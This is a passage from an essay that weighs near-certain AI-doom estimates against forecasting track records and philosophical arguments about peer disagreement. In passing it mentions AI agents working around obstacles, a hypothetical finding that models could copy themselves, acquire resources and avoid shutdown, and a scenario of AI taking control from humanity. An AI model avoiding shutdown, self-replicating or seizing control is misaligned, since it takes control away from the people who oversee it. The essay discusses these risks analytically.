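The moderates and skeptics have track records too, and many of them did badly at predicting the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting mostly geopolitical events. By 2025, 38 of the questions had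 known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
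| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were also much less worried about AI, with a median estimate of about 0.4% for human extinction from AI by 2100, against about 3% for the AI experts. The institute compared individual participants' accuracy on all 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. These results give a pessimist little reason to conclude that the calmest people understood AI least.

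The two findings differ partly because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. Over the whole set, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. AI specialists expected too little of AI, but climate specialists expected too much of climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect more of their own field than outsiders do, which would have made them more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on the hydrogen question.

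The tournament also rewarded betting against dramatic change, a habit that could be disastrous in forecasting doom. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always bets against dramatic change will have an excellent record on such questions until a dramatic change occurs.

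Pooling opinions worked better. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports moving toward one's colleagues' views even when nobody knows which of them is the best forecaster. Pooling doesn't protect against an error that nearly everyone shares, though, and most participants underestimated AI.

Forecasts in other contests showed a similar pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of AI test scores that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, though machine learning researchers had improved by then. The review recommends using records like these to decide how much weight to give each kind of forecaster on longer-range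 questions.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent scoring of AI forecasts and covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public again underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

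Some forecasts were accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

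Some of the most accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress came from people who are seriously worried about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes rapid progress toward AI agents able to take control from humanity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. The scenario's forecasts are easy to check because they include dates and numbers, whereas Yudkowsky has said that he considers naming particular years harmful to clear thinking. But this record doesn't support near-certainty about doom, since Lifland, who helped write the scenario, made the one-in-three estimate that gave Bentham's Bulldog pause.

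### What a better record is worth

A bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano shows how a track record can determine how much weight someone's opinion gets. In early 2022 they published their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky's was above 16% and Christiano's was 8%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the agreed prize as one "bit" of epistemic credit, so a win for Yudkowsky would double the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. The factor of two is 16% divided by 8%, because each person's weight is multiplied by the probability he gave to what happened. If no AI had been able to win gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10% (0.92 ÷ 0.84), because both had thought that outcome likely.

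In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Suppose the pessimist at 98% wins a bet like this against her colleague at 25%, and they had previously given each other equal weight. Her view now gets two-thirds of the weight, so their combined estimate rises from about 62% to 74%:

(2 × 98 + 25) ÷ 3 ≈ 74

If her colleague had won by the same margin, the combined estimate would have fallen to 49%. She would need to win five such bets and lose none to raise it above 95%, since four wins would bring it only to 94%.

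Multiplying the AI experts' advantage over the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes in the tournament makes the experts' view about 65 times as credible, but only if the four wins were independent. All four depended largely on language models improving faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the factor is a little under three. Even a factor of 65 would only raise a skeptic's estimate of doom from 0.4% to about 3%, because that was the AI experts' own estimate, so no reweighting between these two groups could produce near-certainty.

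The calculation also assumes that whoever forecasts mathematics better will judge doom better. If there is only a one in four chance that the skill carries over, the pessimist's win moves the combined estimate from 62% to about 65%. Christiano wrote in advance that an AI gold medal would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, perhaps enough to raise his probability of it by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That conclusion is about timing, not how hard alignment is. The medal may be weak evidence even about capabilities. Epoch AI argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

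### From capability to alignment

Forecasts of capability bear on when someone will build superintelligence, but the pessimist and her colleague disagree about what happens afterwards. Suppose a skeptic had put the chance of superintelligence this century at 20% and the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it at 10%, for a total of 2%. After the past two years she might raise the first figure to 80%, which makes her total 8%. Her estimate has quadrupled, but she has learned nothing from the test scores about whether the 10% was too low.

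The speed of AI progress has some bearing on the second figure, because if AI improves faster than researchers expected, they have less time to work on alignment. A moderate who was counting on ten more years should then be less hopeful. Someone who badly misjudged how fast AI would improve may also be overconfident about other things, but this applies to failed forecasts on both sides, including the forecast that Yudkowsky's team would build its AI by 2010.

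Other past predictions, such as those about the shape of takeoff, bear more directly on the dispute. Moderates such as Christiano and MacAskill expect AI to improve through a series of increasingly capable systems, and so far it has. Large companies have built those systems in public view with vast amounts of computing power, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of AI developed in a basement. He can still argue that a sudden leap will come once AI takes over AI research, so the evidence weakens his view without ruling it out.

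Pessimists and moderates can each claim that evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports their predictions about how AI systems behave. Long before today's language models, pessimists argued that a system pursuing a goal would work around obstacles. The OpenAI agents that Yampolskiy described look like an example. But many moderates also accept that argument, and those who expect warning shots should have expected something similar. Moderates can cite the simple fixes that Jan Leike reported at Anthropic.

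Either side should get credit for how models behave only if it said beforehand how likely that behavior was. The essay that predicts alignment by default bases its optimism on how nice current models seem, so it can't also count their niceness as a successful prediction. Some pessimists say that a weak AI would seem nice whatever its goals, so their track record changes little whether current models behave well or badly. Their 98% estimate then rests on an argument that current systems can't test.

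Suppose that in early 2025 the pessimist had given a 70% chance that simple fixes would substantially improve the models' behavior, and her colleague had given 90%. These invented numbers are plausible for two people who both expected some improvement. When the fixes worked, the weight on his opinion relative to hers would have grown by a factor of 9/7, and their combined estimate would have fallen from 62% to about 57%. Much larger shifts would require predictions on which the two sides sharply disagree.

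Ryan Greenblatt expects AIs well short of superintelligence to do a great deal of useful alignment work. He and a pessimist could start building track records by writing down now what they think those systems will have achieved in a year, and agreeing on who will judge whether the work was any good. The Forecasting Research Institute also has a newer panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the institute wants to find the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. If the institute also asked them to predict how models will behave in situations unlike their training, a good record would be better evidence of their judgment about alignment than one earned by predicting mathematics scores. That record would still come entirely from systems that people could switch off, so it wouldn't test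 the pessimists' main prediction, which is about the first system that people can't switch off.

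## Keeping a view against people accepted as equals

Suppose the pessimist has looked for a reason to discount her colleague's 25% estimate and found none. He knows the arguments, his forecasts have been as good as hers, and she accepts him as a peer. On the equal weight view, she should lower her estimate to about 62%. Many philosophers think she may stay closer to 98%, and a few think she may not have to move at all. Their reasons are quite different, and some support her position much more than others.

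### Whoever judged the evidence correctly

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, denies that two disagreeing peers are in the same position. They were equals before they looked at the evidence, but one of them may then have judged it better, and that seems a good reason to favor that person's opinion. One of two equally skilled chess players can still win a game, and the pessimist can likewise think her colleague got this question wrong without thinking less of his judgment in general. Philosophers call this the right reasons view. If the evidence supports 98%, she may keep that estimate and he should adopt it. If it supports 25%, she should lower her estimate to 25%, and should have done so before she met him.

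Kelly uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, to argue that the number of people who hold a view adds nothing to the arguments for it. Philosophers who know all the arguments disagree about the puzzle. If a tyrant persecuted those who favor one box until none were left, the resulting consensus would be no reason to take two. Kelly also imagines a world with the same arguments where everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favor one box, and doubts that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here. By the same reasoning, the case for doom would be no stronger if all the researchers with moderate estimates had chosen another field.

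The tyrant example works because we know that the dissenters are missing for a reason unrelated to the arguments. The example of the other world is less convincing, because if a hundred able people had separately found an argument compelling and none had found it weak, a student unsure of her own judgment would have some reason to think it was good.

Kelly also gave another argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. After the two researchers compare notes, the pessimist has the original evidence, her own competent judgment of it, and the opposing judgment of another competent person. The two judgments cancel out, so she is back with the original evidence. One reply is that before she met the other researcher, she was already relying on her own judgment as a sign that she had read the evidence correctly. If his judgment cancels hers, she loses that support and should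 end up less confident than she began.

In a more recent defense, Michael Titelbaum argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality. If 98% is the rational estimate of doom given the evidence about AI, it can't be rational to believe that it isn't, however many colleagues disagree.

But neither researcher can tell by introspection which of them judged correctly. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that they may be short of oxygen at their altitude, and that oxygen-deprived pilots get such calculations right only half the time while feeling perfectly clear-headed. If her calculation was correct, the right reasons view allows her to stay as confident as before and fly on, but few people would want to fly with her. Similarly, the pessimist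 would feel just as clear-headed about doom if she had misjudged the evidence.

Suppose a pessimist knows that the evidence supports a doom estimate of either 98% or 25%, and thinks each is equally likely. If she stays at 98%, she is either exactly right or 73 points off, while if she moves to the midpoint, she is 36.5 points off either way. The average error is the same, but if she scores errors by their square, as forecasters often do, moving to the midpoint halves her expected squared error.

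A defender of the right reasons view can answer that a theory of rationality describes what the evidence supports and doesn't have to provide a method for finding that out. That may be right, but then the pessimist can't use the theory to decide whether to lower their estimate. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, adds that the view gives no guidance to someone who has unknowingly misjudged the evidence, which is the error the pessimist needs to guard against.

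### When the evidence counts as well as the opinions

Kelly later gave up the view that dissent counts for nothing. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it. She shows it to a colleague, who examines it carefully and calls it unsound. So does a second, then a third, and eventually the whole profession, and she has made sure that the first few didn't influence one another. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though she is right. The first colleague's dissent must therefore have counted for something, because if it gave her no reason to be less confident, neither would the second's or the third's.

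On what he calls the total evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. He thinks the equal weight view wrongly leaves out the original evidence. In his main example, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two peers misread it, one as supporting 0.7 and the other 0.9. They compare notes and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them, even though both misread the evidence.

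Kelly then argues that if opinions alone settle what is reasonable for two peers, or for ten, it is hard to see why they wouldn't for one. A person who misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.7 would then be reasonable simply because she arrived there. He also compares a colleague's opinion to litmus paper. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid because the two reliably go together, and a forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain for the same reason. It would be odd to let opinions count for everything and evidence like the litmus paper count for nothing.

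The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers open to conciliationists. One is to accept the result. If a logician makes a subtle mistake in a proof, and an able colleague checks it and finds nothing wrong, the logician is surely reasonable to be confident, even though the proof fails. The other is to distinguish a reasonable response from a reasonable belief. Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he owns three cats and two dogs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is reasonable, but the belief is still irrational because it rests on his first conclusion. Similarly, two peers can be right to split the difference and still end up with a bad estimate.

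Kelly's example should worry pessimists who rely on one another. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of doom, and two pessimists have overestimated it at 97% and 99%. After learning each other's estimates, they settle on 98%, and each feels that an able colleague has confirmed the estimate. If Kelly is right, 98% is still unjustified, because the evidence never supported it.

The total evidence view helps the pessimist against her colleague at 25%, provided the evidence really supports 98%. She should then end up between the midpoint of 62% and her original 98%, though Kelly doesn't think any general formula gives the exact place. One way to illustrate this is to count the evidence as extra peers who all say 98%. To keep the average at 95% or above, the evidence would have to count for more than 22 such peers against one dissenter at 25%, and more than 232 against ten.

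Evidence can be strong enough to justify ignoring a peer's disagreement. If a friend you regard as a peer calculates that each person's share of a dinner bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, Kelly thinks you can ignore the answer because your evidence overwhelms your friend's opinion. But the case for doom has no step as obvious to everyone as the fact that a share can't exceed the total, and even the mathematician with a sound proof had to become less confident.

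Kelly argues that as more peers weigh in, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, until the evidence hardly matters. This assumes that the peers think independently. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that in his generation, nearly everyone who studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. If many moderates likewise picked up their views from a few senior people, the pessimist should give less weight to their number and more to the arguments.

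### Can the same evidence support both 25% and 98%?

Kelly's arguments so far rely on uniqueness, the claim that a given body of evidence supports exactly one credence. He thinks uniqueness is false, and if it is, the pessimist and her colleague might both be reasonable.

In his example, you have a credence of 0.7 in some claim, and I have the same evidence but am slightly less confident. Each of us has always thought the other's credence would be reasonable too. It is hard to see why discovering our difference should oblige either of us to change. The example is persuasive partly because the difference is so small, and the gap between 25% and 98% is large.

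A large gap can come from priors, the probabilities people hold before they consider the evidence. The pessimist's odds of 49 to 1 in favor of doom are 147 times her colleague's odds of 1 to 3. If both researchers agree on how strongly the evidence favors doom, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so their prior odds must also have differed by a factor of 147.

| Shared evidence multiplies the odds of doom by | Pessimist must have started at | Colleague must have started at |
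|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 98% | 25% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| 49 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 147 | 25% | 0.2% |

Anyone who calls both final estimates reasonable must also call the starting points behind them reasonable. So-called orthodox Bayesians would, because they allow any priors that are internally consistent. But they would also allow starting points of 99.9999% and 0.0001%, so their approval doesn't show that a starting point is reasonable. If instead only starting points between 30% and 70% are reasonable, evidence that takes one person from 70% to 98% would take another from 30% to 90%. Both people could then be reasonable if they ended at 90% and 98%, but not if they ended at 25% and 98%.

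The researchers may also disagree about what the evidence shows, which is closer to the actual dispute. One thinks well-behaved models are good news, while the other thinks they mean little. A large gap is easier to explain in this case. If they start from the same place and consider five separate pieces of evidence, they end up 147 times apart if she reads each one as about 2.7 times more favorable to doom than he does. No single difference of that size looks unreasonable. But if she leans the same way all five times, the likeliest explanation is that she generally expects the worst or he generally expects the best, and their disagreement gives each of them a reason to wonder whether they have such a tendency.

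Justin thinks conciliationists can accept all this, because they need uniqueness only about accuracy. Two people with different priors may both be rational, but the best available estimate can't be both 25% and 98%. The pessimist wants her estimate to be accurate as well as rational, so she still has to ask whether hers or her peer's is inaccurate.

Defending 98% in this way also limits what the pessimist can claim. If 25% is a reasonable estimate given the same evidence, she can't call her colleagues unreasonable, and she has much less reason to tell governments that the danger is obvious to anyone who looks.

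### Years of failed attempts

The pessimist may deny that her colleague has all her evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has suggested that someone who disagrees with an equally able peer may have an insight they can't put into words. The peer, lacking that insight, would then be judging different evidence.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms writes that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are very pessimistic because they have spent many years looking hard for solutions and "coming up empty-handed". Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog can't reasonably call that pessimism irrational, because he knows almost nothing of the experiences and priors behind it. Harms doesn't want him to adopt MIRI's level of confidence, only to think clearly about the evidence he has. Harms also says that a non-expert who reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and becomes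 as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, since nobody should become extremely confident from a single book on a controversial subject.

Years of failure are evidence that a problem is hard, but how much they should move someone depends on how likely success was if the problem could be solved. As a rough test, suppose doom comes if and only if alignment has no workable solution, and take someone who puts the chance of that at 25%. If a solution exists and MIRI's researchers had an even chance of finding it, their failure raises the estimate to 40%. If they had a 90% chance, it rises to 77%. For it to reach 98%, they must have had about a 99.3% chance, which is hard to believe of a small group working mostly before anyone had built systems much like a superintelligence. The failures alone can't raise the estimate that far, though other evidence may make up the difference.

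Most of this experience isn't private in van Inwagen's sense, either. A researcher can write down what she tried and why it didn't work. If a colleague reads this and still puts the risk at 25%, she can no longer say that he lacks the evidence. But she can't pass on her sense that each new idea will fail in the same way as the last.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example about private evidence from Richard Feldman, a philosopher who defends conciliation. Two people with equally good eyesight stand at a window overlooking a college quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle of it, and the other seems to see nobody there. Neither can give the other the experience, yet both should become much less sure whether the dean is there. Private evidence doesn't justify keeping your view unless you have reason to think it is better than the other person's.

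Moderates also have private experience. Jan Leike has seen simple fixes improve a company's models, Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, and Buck Shlegeris runs a research group. Each presumably has intuitions that someone at MIRI doesn't share about which problems can be solved with effort. Harms's reply works against Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who doesn't do alignment research, but much less well against these researchers.

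Justin offers the pessimist a slightly better version of the argument. He reads Independence narrowly, as ruling out only the reasoning that a particular disagreement puts in doubt. In his example, Rory and Max are peers on commonly known history, and Max denies that the Black Death happened. Rory can't dismiss him by citing what everyone learned at school, but she can cite a magazine article that taught her more. A pessimist whose colleagues are her peers only on the published arguments could similarly appeal to what she has learned in the laboratory. Justin admits that the case gets harder if Max has read the article too. This difficulty applies to the pessimist, because the colleagues who matter most to her also have laboratories.

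If Harms is right, near-certainty also doesn't transfer well from one person to another. Someone who puts doom at 98% after reading the book and a few essays hasn't had the years of failure that are supposed to justify that figure. They are relying on other people's testimony, and the moderates' testimony is also evidence.

### Trusting one's own judgment

Some philosophers think people may favor their own opinions without any special evidence. Richard Foley points out that a person can think only with her own faculties and opinions, and says she may rely on them even when the other side is challenging them. Ralph Wedgwood thinks a modest bias toward one's own beliefs is rational. An outsider may see two equally good researchers, but the pessimist is one of the two, and she can't transfer her basic trust in her own mind to someone else.

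She does have to think with her own mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, on behalf of conciliationists, that her belief that her colleague is a peer is also her own, as is her belief that he disagrees. If she trusts herself, she should trust those beliefs too, and they give her a reason to revise her view. Similarly, after measuring the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, most people still see one as longer but no longer believe it is. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that an opinion doesn't become more rational because I hold it, just as an action doesn't become right because it is mine.

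David Enoch takes a middle position. He thinks that when I find that a peer disagrees with me, I may lower my trust in both of us, but more so in him. Justin suspects Enoch of counting the disagreement twice. I can take it as a sign that I may be wrong or that my peer is wrong. If I have already attributed it to his mistake, it gives me no reason to doubt myself beyond the general knowledge that I am fallible.

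Even if a pessimist is entitled to give her own opinion twice the weight of anyone else's, she would not be able to keep a near-certain estimate. Against one colleague at 25%, she would come down to 74%. Against ten such colleagues, the extra weight would help her much less, and she would come down to 37%, or to 62% if the ten had influenced one another so much that they counted as only two.

### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

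Critics of conciliationism point out that philosophers disagree about it too. If a peer's dissent should lower your confidence, then conciliationists should become less confident in conciliationism. A pessimist could then say that nobody has a right to demand that she follow it.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, develops this into an argument. Apollo follows the equal weight view, which requires him to split the difference with people he considers his equals. He is 70% sure that an injured baseball star will play tonight, and his equally knowledgeable friend Telemachus is 30% sure, so he moves to 50%. But Telemachus and another able friend think the equal weight view is false, so by its own standard Apollo should now be only 50% confident in it. If he is unsure whether to split the difference or stay at the 70% his evidence supports, he should end up somewhere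 between 50% and 70%. He can justify exactly 50% only if he is certain of the equal weight view, and he can't be certain of it while giving his friends' disagreement equal weight. If he tries to fix this by compromising again about how to compromise, his confidence in the view falls to 25%, and then keeps falling toward zero.

Weatherson has since said that the argument is a stronger objection to one motive for the equal weight view than to the view itself. Conciliationists also point out that a principle can be true even if, in some circumstances, nobody could reasonably believe it. Christensen's example is the principle that you should give up an answer you reached after ten minutes' thought if a thousand better-informed people have separately studied the question at length and all reached the opposite answer. This principle is surely right, but if a thousand experts came to reject it,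 following it would mean giving it up.

Elga answers that one should split the difference about everything except how to respond to disagreement. He compares a basic rule of reasoning to a magazine that reviews consumer magazines. Nobody could consistently follow such a magazine if it recommended a rival. Weintraub finds this exception too convenient. A magazine has to earn its top rating on the tests it applies to the others, and the equal weight view seems to fail its own test. A pessimist could just as easily make an exception for views about AI.

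Weintraub prefers to let conciliationists compromise about conciliationism, as long as they do it first. Drivers who suspect their brakes should check them before setting off, and people who doubt their rule for handling disagreement should settle on a better one before applying it to anything else. Suppose one philosopher begins certain of the equal weight view, and a peer is certain that nobody should ever move. The first philosopher needs a credence c in the equal weight view that stays put when she follows each rule in proportion to her confidence in it. The equal weight view puts her credence at one half, and the rival rule leaves it at 1, so:

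c = c × ½ + (1 − c) × 1, which gives c = ⅔

She doesn't have to keep compromising after that, because her peer's opinion is no longer new evidence. Weintraub compares counting it again to reading the same newspaper twice.

Under this result, a pessimist who has two-thirds confidence in splitting the difference and one-third in staying put should move from 98% to about 74% if her colleague's estimate is 25%. That is well above the 62% she would reach by simply splitting the difference, but far from certainty. To remain at 95% or above, she could give the equal weight view no more than about an 8% chance of being right. She would have to be about 92% sure that a peer's disagreement should never move anyone, a very confident position on a question that has divided philosophers for two decades.

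Justin answers a more recent version of the objection. In a 2024 paper, J. Dixon argues that there is "no hope" for conciliationism because any defense of it will rest on premises that some peers reject, so conciliationists will always have to suspend belief in their own defense. Justin replies that this holds only if disagreement always requires people to suspend belief. If they average their credences instead, the result depends on who disagrees and by how much. For instance, if eight philosophers are 85% confident in a premise and two are 5% confident, the average is 69%, so after averaging all ten would think the premise more likely true than not.

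Justin divides conciliationism into claims about peers and a more general claim, that evidence of your own unreliability should affect what you believe about the question itself. He doesn't claim to have proved conciliationism, and philosophers still dispute the general claim, but he thinks that if it is true, conciliation with peers probably follows. A pessimist who rejects the general claim has to accept the uncomfortable idea that she could think she has probably overrated the case for doom and still be 98% sure of doom.

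Steadfast philosophers don't face the same difficulty, since they can consistently ignore those who disagree with them about disagreement. Kelly admits in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that he is unsettled by how many people he respects reject his thesis, but says this gives him no good reason to doubt it. His position is consistent, but consistency isn't evidence that he was right, and he later changed his mind.

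### What a steadfast pessimist still has to show

Even if the steadfast philosophers are right, on the right reasons view the pessimist may keep her estimate of 98% only if the evidence supports it. Her colleague may keep his 25% on the same condition. She therefore can't defend 98% by saying she is allowed to stand firm, because she is allowed to only if 98% was correct in the first place.

Harms does offer evidence of the right kind. Companies train models partly on human ratings, which rewards a model for what its raters approve of, and that may not be what is good. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. Harms thinks that today's models aren't really aligned and seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm. Even if most superintelligent systems were aligned, one that wasn't could be enough to cause disaster, and people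 could use an obedient system to do something terrible. Harms also warns against multiplying guesses about separate stages, which can mislead in either direction. For example, assuming a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years gives a 63% chance of dying over that period, without using any evidence about AI.

These are good reasons to be worried, but they don't obviously justify an estimate of 98%. Harms puts the chance that training on human ratings will play a meaningful part in building superintelligence at below 70%, and thinks the field may go through several fundamental changes of method first. If so, the faults of today's training support the claim that superintelligence built with today's methods would be a disaster, but they are weaker evidence about what people will actually build. A pessimist who wants to be near-certain of disaster needs an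 argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet. Without one, she is entitled to hold steadfastly only to a lower estimate.

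## What long debates between the two sides have shown

If capable people give low estimates of doom because they have missed an argument, they should raise their estimates once someone explains it properly. The Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave little support to this idea. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially toward the other side, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Scott Alexander suspected that the test was too weak, because many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months' discussion amid a dozen other questions might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them. By the time he wrote this, in July 2023, the organizers had already run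 a second study, about AI alone.

### Eight weeks of organized argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute published the results as a report in 2024 and in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy,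 the grantmaker that paid for the study.

The organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy. The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Each also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of the skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

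Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
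| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

Even the small change in the medians had a lot to do with outside events. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the study's definition. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

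If the groups had split the difference between their starting medians, they would have met at about 12.5%. They came nowhere near that, which shows how people behave when they disagree but not whether they were right to behave that way.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues first asked whether the two groups had failed to understand each other. At the end, they had participants list the best three arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The concerned group knew the skeptics thought that extinction would take many separate failures and that killing everyone is hard. The skeptics listed instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to cut corners as arguments for concern. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's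 own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. On average,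 though, learning the answer would only narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Progress in mathematics mattered even less. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The skeptics said their probability of doom would be 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. So, by the participants' own forecasts, the open problems AI has solved since then should have left the two groups about as far apart as before.

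The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450, so part of their dispute was about timing. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave human well-being very low. The concerned group saw a 40% chance. Both medians were far below 98%, even though the question covered a thousand years and a much wider range of disasters.

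The last explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly if something smarter than them arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought a poor guide to the future. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something smarter than they are.

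### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would say their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

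Rosenberg and colleagues think that if Soares halved his estimate of the chance of doom, the participants would mostly take this as a sign that new evidence had come to light. If so, a pessimist can consistently say that she would then lower her own estimate a lot, while giving little weight to what Shah or Nanda thinks today, because she has already taken their present views into account. But she can't also say that other people's opinions are no evidence about doom. And if she would respond only to Soares, she needs a reason to trust his judgment more than theirs, other than that he agrees with her.

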